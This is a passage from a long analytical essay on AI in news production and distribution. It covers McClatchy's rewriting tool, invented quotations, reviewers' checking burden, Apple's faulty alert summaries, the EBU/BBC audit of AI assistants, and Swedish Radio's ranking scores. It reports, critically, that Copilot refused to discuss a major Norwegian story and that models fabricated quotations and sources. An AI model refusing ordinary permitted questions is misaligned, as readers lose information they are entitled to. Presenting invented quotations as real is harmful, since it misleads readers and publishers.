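In early 2026, McClatchy, which owns newspapers in nearly 30 American markets, began using the Content Scaling Agent, a tool that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. An editor gives it links to one or more published McClatchy stories and chooses up to five audiences. The tool then writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes a *Miami Herald* story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves. The tool cut it to 212 words, including a note about AI.

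CNET's editors had started from an outline, but these articles started from reporting by McClatchy's own staff, so a reviewer had something to compare them with. Company policy also gave the review to the reporters who had written the original, the people best placed to do it. The check still failed in April 2026, when the *Sacramento Bee* used the tool for an article on the women who had accused Eric Swalwell, a congressman who later resigned, of sexual assault. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), and the reporters missed it when they reviewed the article.

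The *Bee* removed the line without printing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, replied that the reporters had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had made the change because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by his account, the *Bee* never told readers of the first version that a statement in it might have come from someone else.

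CJR suggested that the reporters missed the error because the tool had given them the extra job of looking for mistakes they would not have made themselves. A reporter is also likely to notice an unfamiliar fact in a summary of his own work, but here the details may all have been familiar and only linked to the wrong person or thing.

The *Bee*'s reporters had objected to the tool before the error. On 27 March, 31 of the 35 members of the paper's union invoked a contract clause that let them withhold their names from the tool's articles, as TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reported. At a staff meeting that month, Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, had said that the company would keep using the names of reporters whose contracts gave them no such right. Another executive, Eric Nelson, said the names showed "authority" to Google.

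### Quotations that nobody spoke

Several newspapers made a different mistake, printing direct quotations that a model had made by summarizing someone's views. In April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who changed parties "turncoats", a word he had not used. In a correction more than two weeks later, the paper acknowledged that the remark was an AI-generated summary and that the reporter should have checked it. The reporter ran the paper's Canada bureau and would have known Poilievre's opinions well, but this probably did not help because the invented remark matched them.

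The following month, a journalist at the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in one of the paper's older articles. The tool had not received the article, and it made up the experts and what they said. In 2025 another Danish paper, *Politiken*, printed a fact box with errors about an author's books and prizes. Its staff had a tool that drew on the paper's own archive, but somebody used an open AI tool instead, and nobody checked the result.

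*Fjell-Ljom*, a small newspaper in the Norwegian mountain town of Røros, had the same problem in tests. Its editor, Liv Maren Mæhre Vold, and a colleague write in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (2026) that the paper had tried AI on hundreds of stories since January. When staff asked a model to summarise meeting minutes that contained no quotations, its answer several times included some. Their content was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. This happened less often after the paper added a step in which the model checked the quotations in its own answer.

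An editor who reads only the finished summary cannot spot a quotation that is missing from the source. A program can easily find one, without using judgment, by searching the source for each sentence in quotation marks. *Fjell-Ljom*'s editors have adopted a similar principle. They want to use fixed rules for any task such rules can handle, and they leave the final word to a person when a task needs news judgment or a mistake would do serious harm.

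### Checking in Norway

*I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives the fullest account of the effort human checking takes. Christoph Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much time they spent on checking, and none had measured it. Two of them, the publisher Schibsted Media and its regional daily *Bergens Tidende*, help fund his centre, and he was preparing a grant application with the third, *Fjell-Ljom*.

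At *VG*, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks each suggestion before a journalist reviews it, and in some newsrooms an editor reviews it too. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

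This figure shows that the second model has some effect, but it shows little about what is left for the journalist to do. Two invented cases with the same rejection rate illustrate the difference.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 600 | 600 |
| Faulty attempts | 90 | 200 |
| Faulty attempts rejected | 80 | 90 |
| Sound attempts rejected | 20 | 10 |
| Total rejected | 100 | 100 |
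| Faulty attempts passed to the journalist | 10 of 500 (2%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

In the first case, the journalist finds a fault in one suggestion in fifty and may stop checking. In the second, he has to rewrite more than a fifth of them. To tell the cases apart, Schibsted would need people to examine a sample of the suggestions that the second model accepted.

*Bergens Tidende* does not currently allow AI to write its stories. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day, and a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor looks at it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimated that this takes the reporter a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes.

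By those estimates, a reporter saves between one and nearly five minutes a story, or about 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. The saving is smaller if the editor's check is an extra task. The development editor guessed that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. He said invented facts almost never occur, and the newspaper does not know of any critical mistake it has published this way.

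Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that invented content is "surprisingly common" in AI-generated text in general. Trattner was discussing only summaries of a text supplied to the model. He could not tell whether summarizing produces fewer errors or whether reporters catch them faster.

Other Norwegian newsrooms may be less careful. Håvard Wannebo, one of two AI mentors who visited 60 newsrooms for the country's association of local newspapers, admitted he had seen serious cases (Silvola, 2026, *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*). The mentors said their job was often to slow people down.

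### Why the reporter checks faster

To check a sentence, a person compares it with what he knows to be true. A reporter who attended the meeting and read the documents has the comparison in his head or his notes. Anyone else has to find the documents, read them and perhaps telephone someone. The time for a proper check is roughly

time = *r* + (*n* − *k*) × *s*

where *r* is the time it takes to read the text, *n* is the number of factual claims in it, *k* is how many of them the checker already knows about, and *s* is the time it takes to look one up.

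In a hypothetical case, a model drafts a short item with six factual claims about a town council meeting. Reading the item takes half a minute, looking up each claim takes two minutes, and typing the item by hand takes four.

| Checker | Claims already known | Writing it himself | Proper check | Reading it only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter who attended | 6 | 4 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colleague who covers the council | 3 | 10 minutes | 6.5 | 0.5 |
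| Night editor | 0 | 16 minutes | 12.5 | 0.5 |

The machine saves all three people the same three and a half minutes, because it only does the typing. Typing is most of the reporter's job, but the night editor still has to spend twelve minutes looking things up. He can skip that by reading the item and approving it because it sounds right, and his approval will look exactly like the reporter's. If the item is accurate, as it usually will be, nobody will find out that he skipped the check.

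Surveys of office workers show how much time can be lost when someone else does the checking. Trattner cites one by the software company Workday, in which 3,200 employees of large companies reported losing to rework nearly 40 per cent of the time that AI saved them. In another, by researchers at BetterUp and Stanford, 1,150 American employees estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Both figures are the workers' own estimates and concern documents longer than a news summary.

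The formula shows what a careful check requires, but not that the check will succeed. The *Bee*'s reporters knew their story, and CNET's editors presumably knew that a savings account does not double a deposit in a year.

### Tired reviewers and trusting ones

The amount of material to review became a problem at Scroll, an Indian news site. Sannuta Raghu, who runs its AI products, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that staff now closely check text they would once have been comfortable publishing, and that this "is causing fatigue". Scroll therefore limits how much AI-assisted output each person has to review. The limit is sensible, but it means the site can publish only as much AI-assisted text as staff have time to read.

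Annika Ruoranen, who used to oversee AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said that checking AI output falls on already overloaded middle managers. Several McClatchy journalists similarly told the reporter Mark Keierleber that correcting an AI tool's output came on top of their existing work, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

Reviewers with plenty of time may still accept AI output too easily. In a 2026 working paper, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton describe "cognitive surrender", which means handing judgment, effort and responsibility over to AI, especially when its answers are fluent and confident. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted the AI's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and their confidence still rose. The studies were not about newsrooms, and editors whose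 job is to find mistakes might do better. But CNET's editors let through errors written in the same fluent, confident tone.

Explaining how a system works may not help much either. Sorrentino and colleagues cite research in which people still trusted a system too much or too little after its designers made it more transparent. They also argue that a tool that imitates a publication's style gains authority with the publication's staff, because the text already sounds like something they would print.

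Even an alert reviewer who reads one article at a time will miss patterns that appear only across many articles. James Fletcher, who is responsible for AI policy at the BBC, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which nobody can see in a single text but which shows up across 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to review a system's whole output for patterns, as well as individual articles. The usual human check covers verification and wording, so if a tool gives too much space to crime, or quotes officials more often than the people affected by their decisions, every article can pass review while the coverage as a whole is lopsided. Gans found the same imbalance in the 1960s by counting stories that editors had approved one at a time without noticing it.

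### Article 50 and editorial responsibility

European Union law now gives publishers a reason to keep the human check. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine produced it. A publisher is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Reuters Institute article.

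Under the exemption, accountability takes the place of a label. Newspapers have always worked in a similar way. Readers weren't told which paragraphs came from an agency, a junior reporter or a rewrite desk, and they complained to the editor about any of them. Publishers also don't have to put the same warning on an article whose spelling a machine corrected as on one a machine wrote entirely.

Deciding what counts as review is difficult. Veronika Macurova Krizova, a lawyer who oversees AI at Czech Television, helped develop the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. She doubts that the exemption will work well in practice, because a journalist can easily end up with "an almost ready final piece" without opening the cited sources.

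The EU rule did not apply to the American cases, but they show how much its exemption could cover. The *Sun-Times* would not have qualified, since nobody there had read the reading list. CNET could have claimed the exemption for all 77 of its explainers, including the 41 it later corrected, because editors had worked on every one and its managers answered for the result. The *Bee* could have claimed it too. A rule that requires a review is much easier to enforce than one that requires a good review, but a night editor who reads for half a minute might satisfy the first kind as well as a reporter who knows the story.

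### Coverage that staff could not supply

The publishers' best argument for machine-written news is that many stories would otherwise not exist. Richland Source had ten staff, including one full-time sports reporter, to cover an area with well over 20 high schools. On a typical night its reporters could cover three games, and the software wrote short reports on three others. Allred argued that these reports gave information to people who would otherwise have had none. Supporters of the AP's earnings stories made the same argument, and it is persuasive here too, provided the scores are right.

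Chris Quinn, who edits the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* and its website, Cleveland.com, has tried to give his reporters more time outside the office. In October 2025 he advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist". CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reported that the new employee would have a chatbot turn reporters' material into articles, then check the facts. Newspapers long divided the work in a similar way, with rewrite desks where someone in the office wrote up what a reporter dictated by telephone. Quinn has also said his staff can cover Ohio counties they might otherwise ignore because software searches local websites and sends reporters tips, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*.

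The arrangement still needs someone to check the article, and the formula suggests that it should be the reporter. A rewrite specialist who knows the meeting only from the notes can check the article against them, which would catch an invented quotation, but cannot tell whether the model has emphasized the wrong point.

Others stress speed. In December 2025 Business Insider, which had laid off a fifth of its staff in May, began a trial of AI-written briefs on subjects such as lottery jackpots and the deaths of chief executives, with human editors supervising. Its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* that further reporting would not add much to such stories, and that AI did not do the work of meeting people and gaining their trust. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, used AI to publish more than 600 articles in eight months.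 In the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*, he argued that having machines gather raw material for a journalist to check should be "a journalist's dream".

Lichtenberg's argument holds if the journalist checks the material. A journalist who produces 75 articles a month over 21 working days would have roughly two hours for each. That is enough time to verify a short article based on a few documents, but not one that depends on a dozen interviews.

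McClatchy's case for its tool is weaker on coverage, because the tool mostly produces new versions of stories its reporters have already covered. Nelson told staff, "we need more stories and we need more inventory", meaning more pages to sell advertising on. The tool did bring in readers, writing four of the company's five most popular articles in April 2026. Executives also reported that revenue had fallen by $34 million in a year and that digital subscriber numbers had begun to fall. The tool was too new to have caused most of this, but its popular articles had not yet reversed the trend. The company also said it had 35 more reporting positions than a year earlier.

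One of the tool's articles reworked a *Centre Daily Times* report about renovations at the Pennsylvania Military Museum. The reporter had made clear that the museum would not reopen until the following year. The new version told people searching for something to do on Memorial Day weekend that the museum was closed. It may well have been accurate, so a check for factual errors would have found none, but an editor concerned with selection would have asked whether anyone needed to read it.

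Faster production can also make it unclear who is responsible for a story. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter for the *Plain Dealer*, discovered that Cleveland.com had published an article under her name while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site replaced her name with that of its Express Desk, which uses AI tools to help produce articles, and added a note saying the byline had been a mistake.

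## Phone summaries and AI assistants, 2024–2026

The reviewers at CNET and the *Sacramento Bee* worked for the organisations that published the text. From 2024, a growing number of readers got news that had been reworded outside the newsroom. Apple's phones shortened publishers' alerts and combined several into one line. Search engines merged several outlets' reports into a paragraph above the results. AI assistants wrote a new answer to each question from whatever articles they found. The newsroom's name often stayed on the result, but none of its editors saw the new wording.

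### Apple's notification summaries

Apple released its first set of AI features in the United States in October 2024 and in Britain on 11 December. One of them condensed notifications. When a locked screen held several alerts from the same app, a language model replaced them with a single line that summarised each in a few words, separated by semicolons. The app's icon stayed beside the line, and only a small symbol showed that Apple's software had written it.

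On 13 December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of three of its alerts, which began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was in custody, accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and had not shot himself. The other two parts of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The software had shortened a true BBC alert to four words, although its meaning depended on who had shot whom.

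Summaries of other publishers' alerts were also wrong. In November 2024, after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested". Ken Schwencke, who had built the *Los Angeles Times*'s Quakebot and by then worked at ProPublica, posted a screenshot of it. In January 2025 a summary of BBC alerts said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a Brazilian player.

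The BBC could not have checked these summaries even if Apple had offered to show them, because each phone wrote its own from whichever alerts its owner had left unread. Apple published no error rate, and the screenshots don't show how often the summaries were wrong.

Apple first responded publicly on 6 January, when it described the features as a test version, promised a clearer label and encouraged users to report mistakes. Ten days later it switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a trial release, and the change reached all users on 27 January. Summaries for other kinds of app stayed on, in italics. Apple brought the news summaries back in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now choose whether to have them, and see a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. The summaries are meant to save readers from opening each alert, but readers now have to open the alerts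 to check that the summaries are accurate.

### Twenty-two broadcasters test four assistants

The BBC had also begun testing AI assistants, which write much longer texts. Its first test used answers generated in December 2024. It ran the second with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

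The broadcasters chose 30 questions from what their audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra questions of local interest. They were not told which assistant had written each answer. They judged accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader on that point.

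Overall, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy, at 20 per cent.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context | Quotations (answers containing any) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
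| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% | 12% |

Gemini raised the headline figure considerably; the other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34 per cent of answers. Gemini was about as accurate as the others, and all four had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers. But it often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to anything by CBC. The EBU and BBC team suspected that the request to use a broadcaster's sources had caused this. Few ordinary users phrase questions that way, so the sourcing figure may overstate how often they would see such problems.

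The BBC could compare its own answers from the two rounds. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers to 37 per cent of 237. To see whether chance could explain such a change, divide the difference between the shares by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p* is the share of faulty answers in each round and *n* is the number of answers. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The result for the overall improvement is 3.4. The share of answers with accuracy faults fell only from 31 per cent to 25, a result of 1.6, so the assistants may not have become more accurate. The clearer gains were in citing sources, giving context and separating opinion from fact.

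The two rounds also differed in ways that should have had opposite effects on the results. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, which should have made the second look worse. The organisers of the second round had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which should have made it look better.

The raters worked for organisations with a grievance against AI companies. The Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is among several news organisations suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. To reduce bias, the study hid the assistants' names, and each broadcaster's project team checked every issue that a journalist had rated significant. The study did not put the broadcasters' own stories through the same test, so it cannot show how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom.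 Newsrooms make similar mistakes. In *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, the Pakistani newspaper The News reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as pope "several months after his death", but ChatGPT gave that answer on 28 May, about five weeks after he died on 21 April.

### The errors sorted by editorial function

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanied the study, lists 38 kinds of error under headings that follow the rating categories. Sorted by editorial function instead, the errors divide roughly as follows.

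| Function | Kinds of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2 | Copilot refused to discuss a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of Norway's biggest stories |
| Comparison | 5 | Perplexity cited a satirical Dutch site on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute |
| Timing | 3 | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 |
| Verification | 12 | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article that did not exist, about an EU policy that did not exist either |
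| Proportion | 2 | Copilot gave one side of a radio debate and left out the other |
| Restraint | 1 | ChatGPT named a young victim in a trial whom Norwegian news outlets had generally not named |
| Wording | 9 | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", when his words were "a very stupid thing to do" |
| Accountability | 4 | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán |

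Some placements are debatable, and the number of kinds doesn't show how often each occurred. Restraint may have only one entry because most of the 30 questions involved little that the assistants needed to withhold.

Like the software that resurfaced an old report of United's bankruptcy, assistants treated old reports as new. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. Assistants also mixed reports from different days, which may be why 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant issues apart from sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

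Assistants also rarely declined to answer, doing so for 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first test. An editor who is unsure of a death toll can hold the story for the next edition, while an assistant has a user waiting, though it could still say that nobody knows yet. One BBC journalist complained that an assistant instead tried to "fill the gap with explanation".

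Several errors were omissions. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11 per cent. It left out the source's caveat that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, which made the share 86 per cent. Both counts in the answer were correct, and a program that checked each against the source would have passed them.

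In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about Musk's alleged salute and treated the lack of coverage as a report, concluding that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not made one. None of the 38 errors concerns corrections, perhaps because the journalists rated single answers and had no later version to look at.

### Newer systems in 2026

The companies have since replaced the systems that the broadcasters tested. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with web search over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, from that day's stories on each of six BBC services, including the American and Hindi ones, for a total of 2,100. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 per cent correctly, GPT-5 answered 85 per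 cent, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69 per cent.

The best systems scored 11 to 13 per cent lower when they had to write the answer themselves, which is how people normally use them. Models that scored 88 to 96 per cent on sound questions scored 19 to 70 per cent when the questions contained a false detail, as questions from people who half remember a story often do. One model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time.

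Chatbots handled deliberate falsehoods better than many researchers had feared. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. Ordinary search results failed more often than the chatbots, counting a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them.

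Some answers were partly right. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An editor who could find none would have said so in the first paragraph or dropped the story.

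Chatbots did worse on political questions. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). AI judges marked the answers using the rules in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which count a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it.

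That figure is easier to reconcile with the high scores in the BBC quiz than it looks. If an answer makes *n* claims and each has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an answer makes 22 claims and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, 36 per cent of such answers will contain at least one mistake. Long answers can therefore mislead many readers even when each sentence is very likely to be right, particularly if the wrong sentence is the one they need.

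A study of voting advice in October 2026 tested seven chatbots and search tools on how, when and where to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarised NPR's report, 13.9 per cent of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

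### How an assistant picks its sources

When an AI assistant searches the web, it turns the question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns pages, software selects passages that seem to match, and the language model writes an answer from them and attaches links. Most of the comparison between reports therefore happens during the searching and matching, before there is an answer for a person to judge.

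Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of errors came from this search, because the assistant either landed on the wrong page or found nothing relevant. When it had the right page, it almost always read it correctly. In an invented example, an assistant finds the right article for 90 of every 100 questions and reads 98 per cent of those articles correctly. It guesses on the other 10 questions and gets half of them right because it can choose from a list of answers.

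accuracy = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 93.2%

Missing articles cause 5 errors in every 100 questions and misreading causes 1.8, so search failures account for nearly three-quarters of the errors. Most of the guesses would also fail without a list of options.

AI assistants draw on quite different sources for the same events, so a reader's choice of chatbot partly determines whose reporting they get. Every model scored lowest in Hindi, with an average of 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services. This was apparently because the models' searches returned English pages. Assistants answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

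Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the summaries that Google puts above its search results. The sites cited in these summaries were more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, but nearly 30 per cent of the cited sites did not appear in those results at all. Google evidently chooses sources for its summaries differently from how it ranks search results. The researchers then split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 per cent of them, mostly because the pages did not mention them. Summaries with better sources were not noticeably more faithful to those sources.

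Suzgun and colleagues were more optimistic about how well models read their sources, but they asked for one fact at a time, while Xu and colleagues checked every claim in a paragraph. Google told NPR that a summary sometimes draws on several pages and on extra searches the user did not request. That may explain some of the unsupported claims, but a reader who clicks the link won't find those claims on the page.

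Which sources assistants use also depends on what publishers allow. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU study normally block assistants from their sites, and lifted the blocks only for the test. Radio-Canada found that 58 per cent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were from Wikipedia, possibly because of the lawsuit. When careful publishers block assistants, the assistants rely more on other sources. In Forum AI's test, the chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35 per cent of their answers on foreign policy, although that category includes Al Jazeera as well as Russia's RT. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

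### Who uses AI for news, and how far they trust it

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries, only 7 per cent of respondents, and 15 per cent of those under 25, deliberately got news from a chatbot each week. But about half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Google's summaries reach over 2 billion people, some of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the summaries.

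Many people trust AI summaries despite this record. In a survey the BBC published with the EBU study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Americans who get news from chatbots seem warier, as about half reported seeing news there that they thought was inaccurate.

Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Most readers have no independent knowledge of the events and are not paid to look things up. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, suggests the easier step of asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and answer again. He says the second answer is usually better.

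### Who answers for an error

Publishers object that they lose trust because of words they did not write. The *Guardian* made a similar complaint about MSN's poll in 2023. The BBC's survey supports the objection, as 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, and people held both the AI company and the news organisation responsible. In one answer, ChatGPT cited a BBC article for the claim that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after the convicted man was exonerated, but the article made clear that they had reopened it during his appeal. A BBC journalist thought this unfair to the police and likely to bring a complaint, which would probably have gone to the BBC.

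The broadcasters want AI companies to publish their error rates by language and country, and they want more control over how assistants use their articles. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) added that the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and the integrity of information.

Publishers also have a commercial interest. The *Financial Times* reported a fall of 25 to 30 per cent in readers arriving from search engines. Well over half of the pages that Google's summaries cite carry advertising, which earns nothing if the reader stops at the summary. The complaints about accuracy may still be valid, but publishers would lose readers even if the summaries were perfect.

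AI companies mostly say that they work on accuracy and that the final check is up to the user. Responding to NPR, Microsoft said that it bases its answers on search results, tells people they are using AI and encourages them to review the sources. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them. Google disputed the test, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. Anthropic said Claude is designed to be accurate and to note when claims are disputed, and it welcomed independent feedback.

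Google's objection is partly fair, since a question built on a false story is not typical. Expecting users to check the answers is harder to defend when the product's appeal is that they don't have to read the sources. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI and once managed Meta's relations with publishers, expects business customers to push AI companies towards accuracy, because they pay for it. The general public mostly uses free versions, so they will benefit only if companies make the same improvements to those.

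Companies do correct answers after someone complains. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google updated some of its responses. These changes help people who ask later, but none of the companies told NPR that it would contact people who had already read a wrong answer. A newspaper can print a correction where its regular readers will see it, but each AI answer goes to one person.

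## Writing news judgment into software, 2019–2026

Facebook ranked posts by how each user would probably respond, and AI assistants choose their sources through searches that no news editor designed. Some news organisations and researchers tried instead to build editors' judgment into software. They asked editors what makes a story worth running, wrote the answers down as scores, rules or instructions, and had a program apply them. The AP had done this for the wording of its earnings stories. Selection and proportion are harder to write down, because editors disagree about both and cannot always give their reasons.

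### Swedish Radio's scores

In the spring of 2015 the staff of *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Stockholm newspaper, tried scoring ordinary news stories. According to an article published by WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers, the staff gave 2.5 to the opening of a Strindberg play, 3.5 to a 4 per cent fall in the stock market and 4.0 to a proposal by the prime minister for more security cameras in central Stockholm. They also estimated how long each story would interest readers. Software used the two figures to arrange a new front page.

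Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, later spent about a year building a similar system for its news clips, which run for a minute or two. Zachrison (2020), the manager in charge of its digital news development, described the system in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*. Before a clip goes out, an editor rates the size of the story as "extraordinary", "large", "standard" or "light". The editor also rates how well the clip meets the broadcaster's public service values, such as reporting from the scene, letting affected people speak or covering a neglected place, and sets a life span, which is short for a traffic report and long for an investigation. The software turns these ratings into a score.

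The score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. Suppose an important story starts with 25 points and leads the list, and every story loses 3 points an hour. After two hours it has 19 points, so a new story with average ratings that enters with 20 goes above it, even if the older one matters more to somebody who has just opened the app. An editor can slow the fall by choosing a long life span, but he normally does this before publication, when he can't know how the story will develop.

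In September 2020 the broadcaster's local newsrooms began letting the software arrange their playlists and web pages, which digital editors had previously arranged by hand. Swedish Radio's journalists still chose the events, checked the facts and reported the clips. Zachrison wrote that the system saved time and made the order depend less on who was at the desk that day. He also admitted that local editors rated most items "standard". Because scores fall with age, stories with the same rating appear newest first.

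Editors were still rating clips four years later, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). Swedish Radio had analysed 32,600 clips and found that those rated high for both news value and public service value were listened to 30 to 40 per cent more. But the same ratings moved those clips up the playlists, where more people would have heard them anyway, so the finding is weaker evidence for the editors' judgment than it looks.

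The system probably changed reporters' work more than it changed playlists. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, concluded that its main effects came from the categories rather than the sorting. Stories that gave a sense of being on the spot got higher ratings, so reporters spent less time at their desks and used sound more inventively. The ratings also gave managers a constant supply of data for monitoring the work and intervening, which publishers did not have for editors like Mr. Gates in 1949. *Managing Public Service*, another study of the project, found that the project collected data on journalists' activities for various purposes besides sorting.

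In 2025 Sveriges Radio added an AI search function to its app that answers a listener's question with a summary and references to the broadcaster's reports, according to its *Public service-redovisning 2025* (2026). What the listener hears about there depends largely on his question rather than on an editor's rating.

### News values in a prompt

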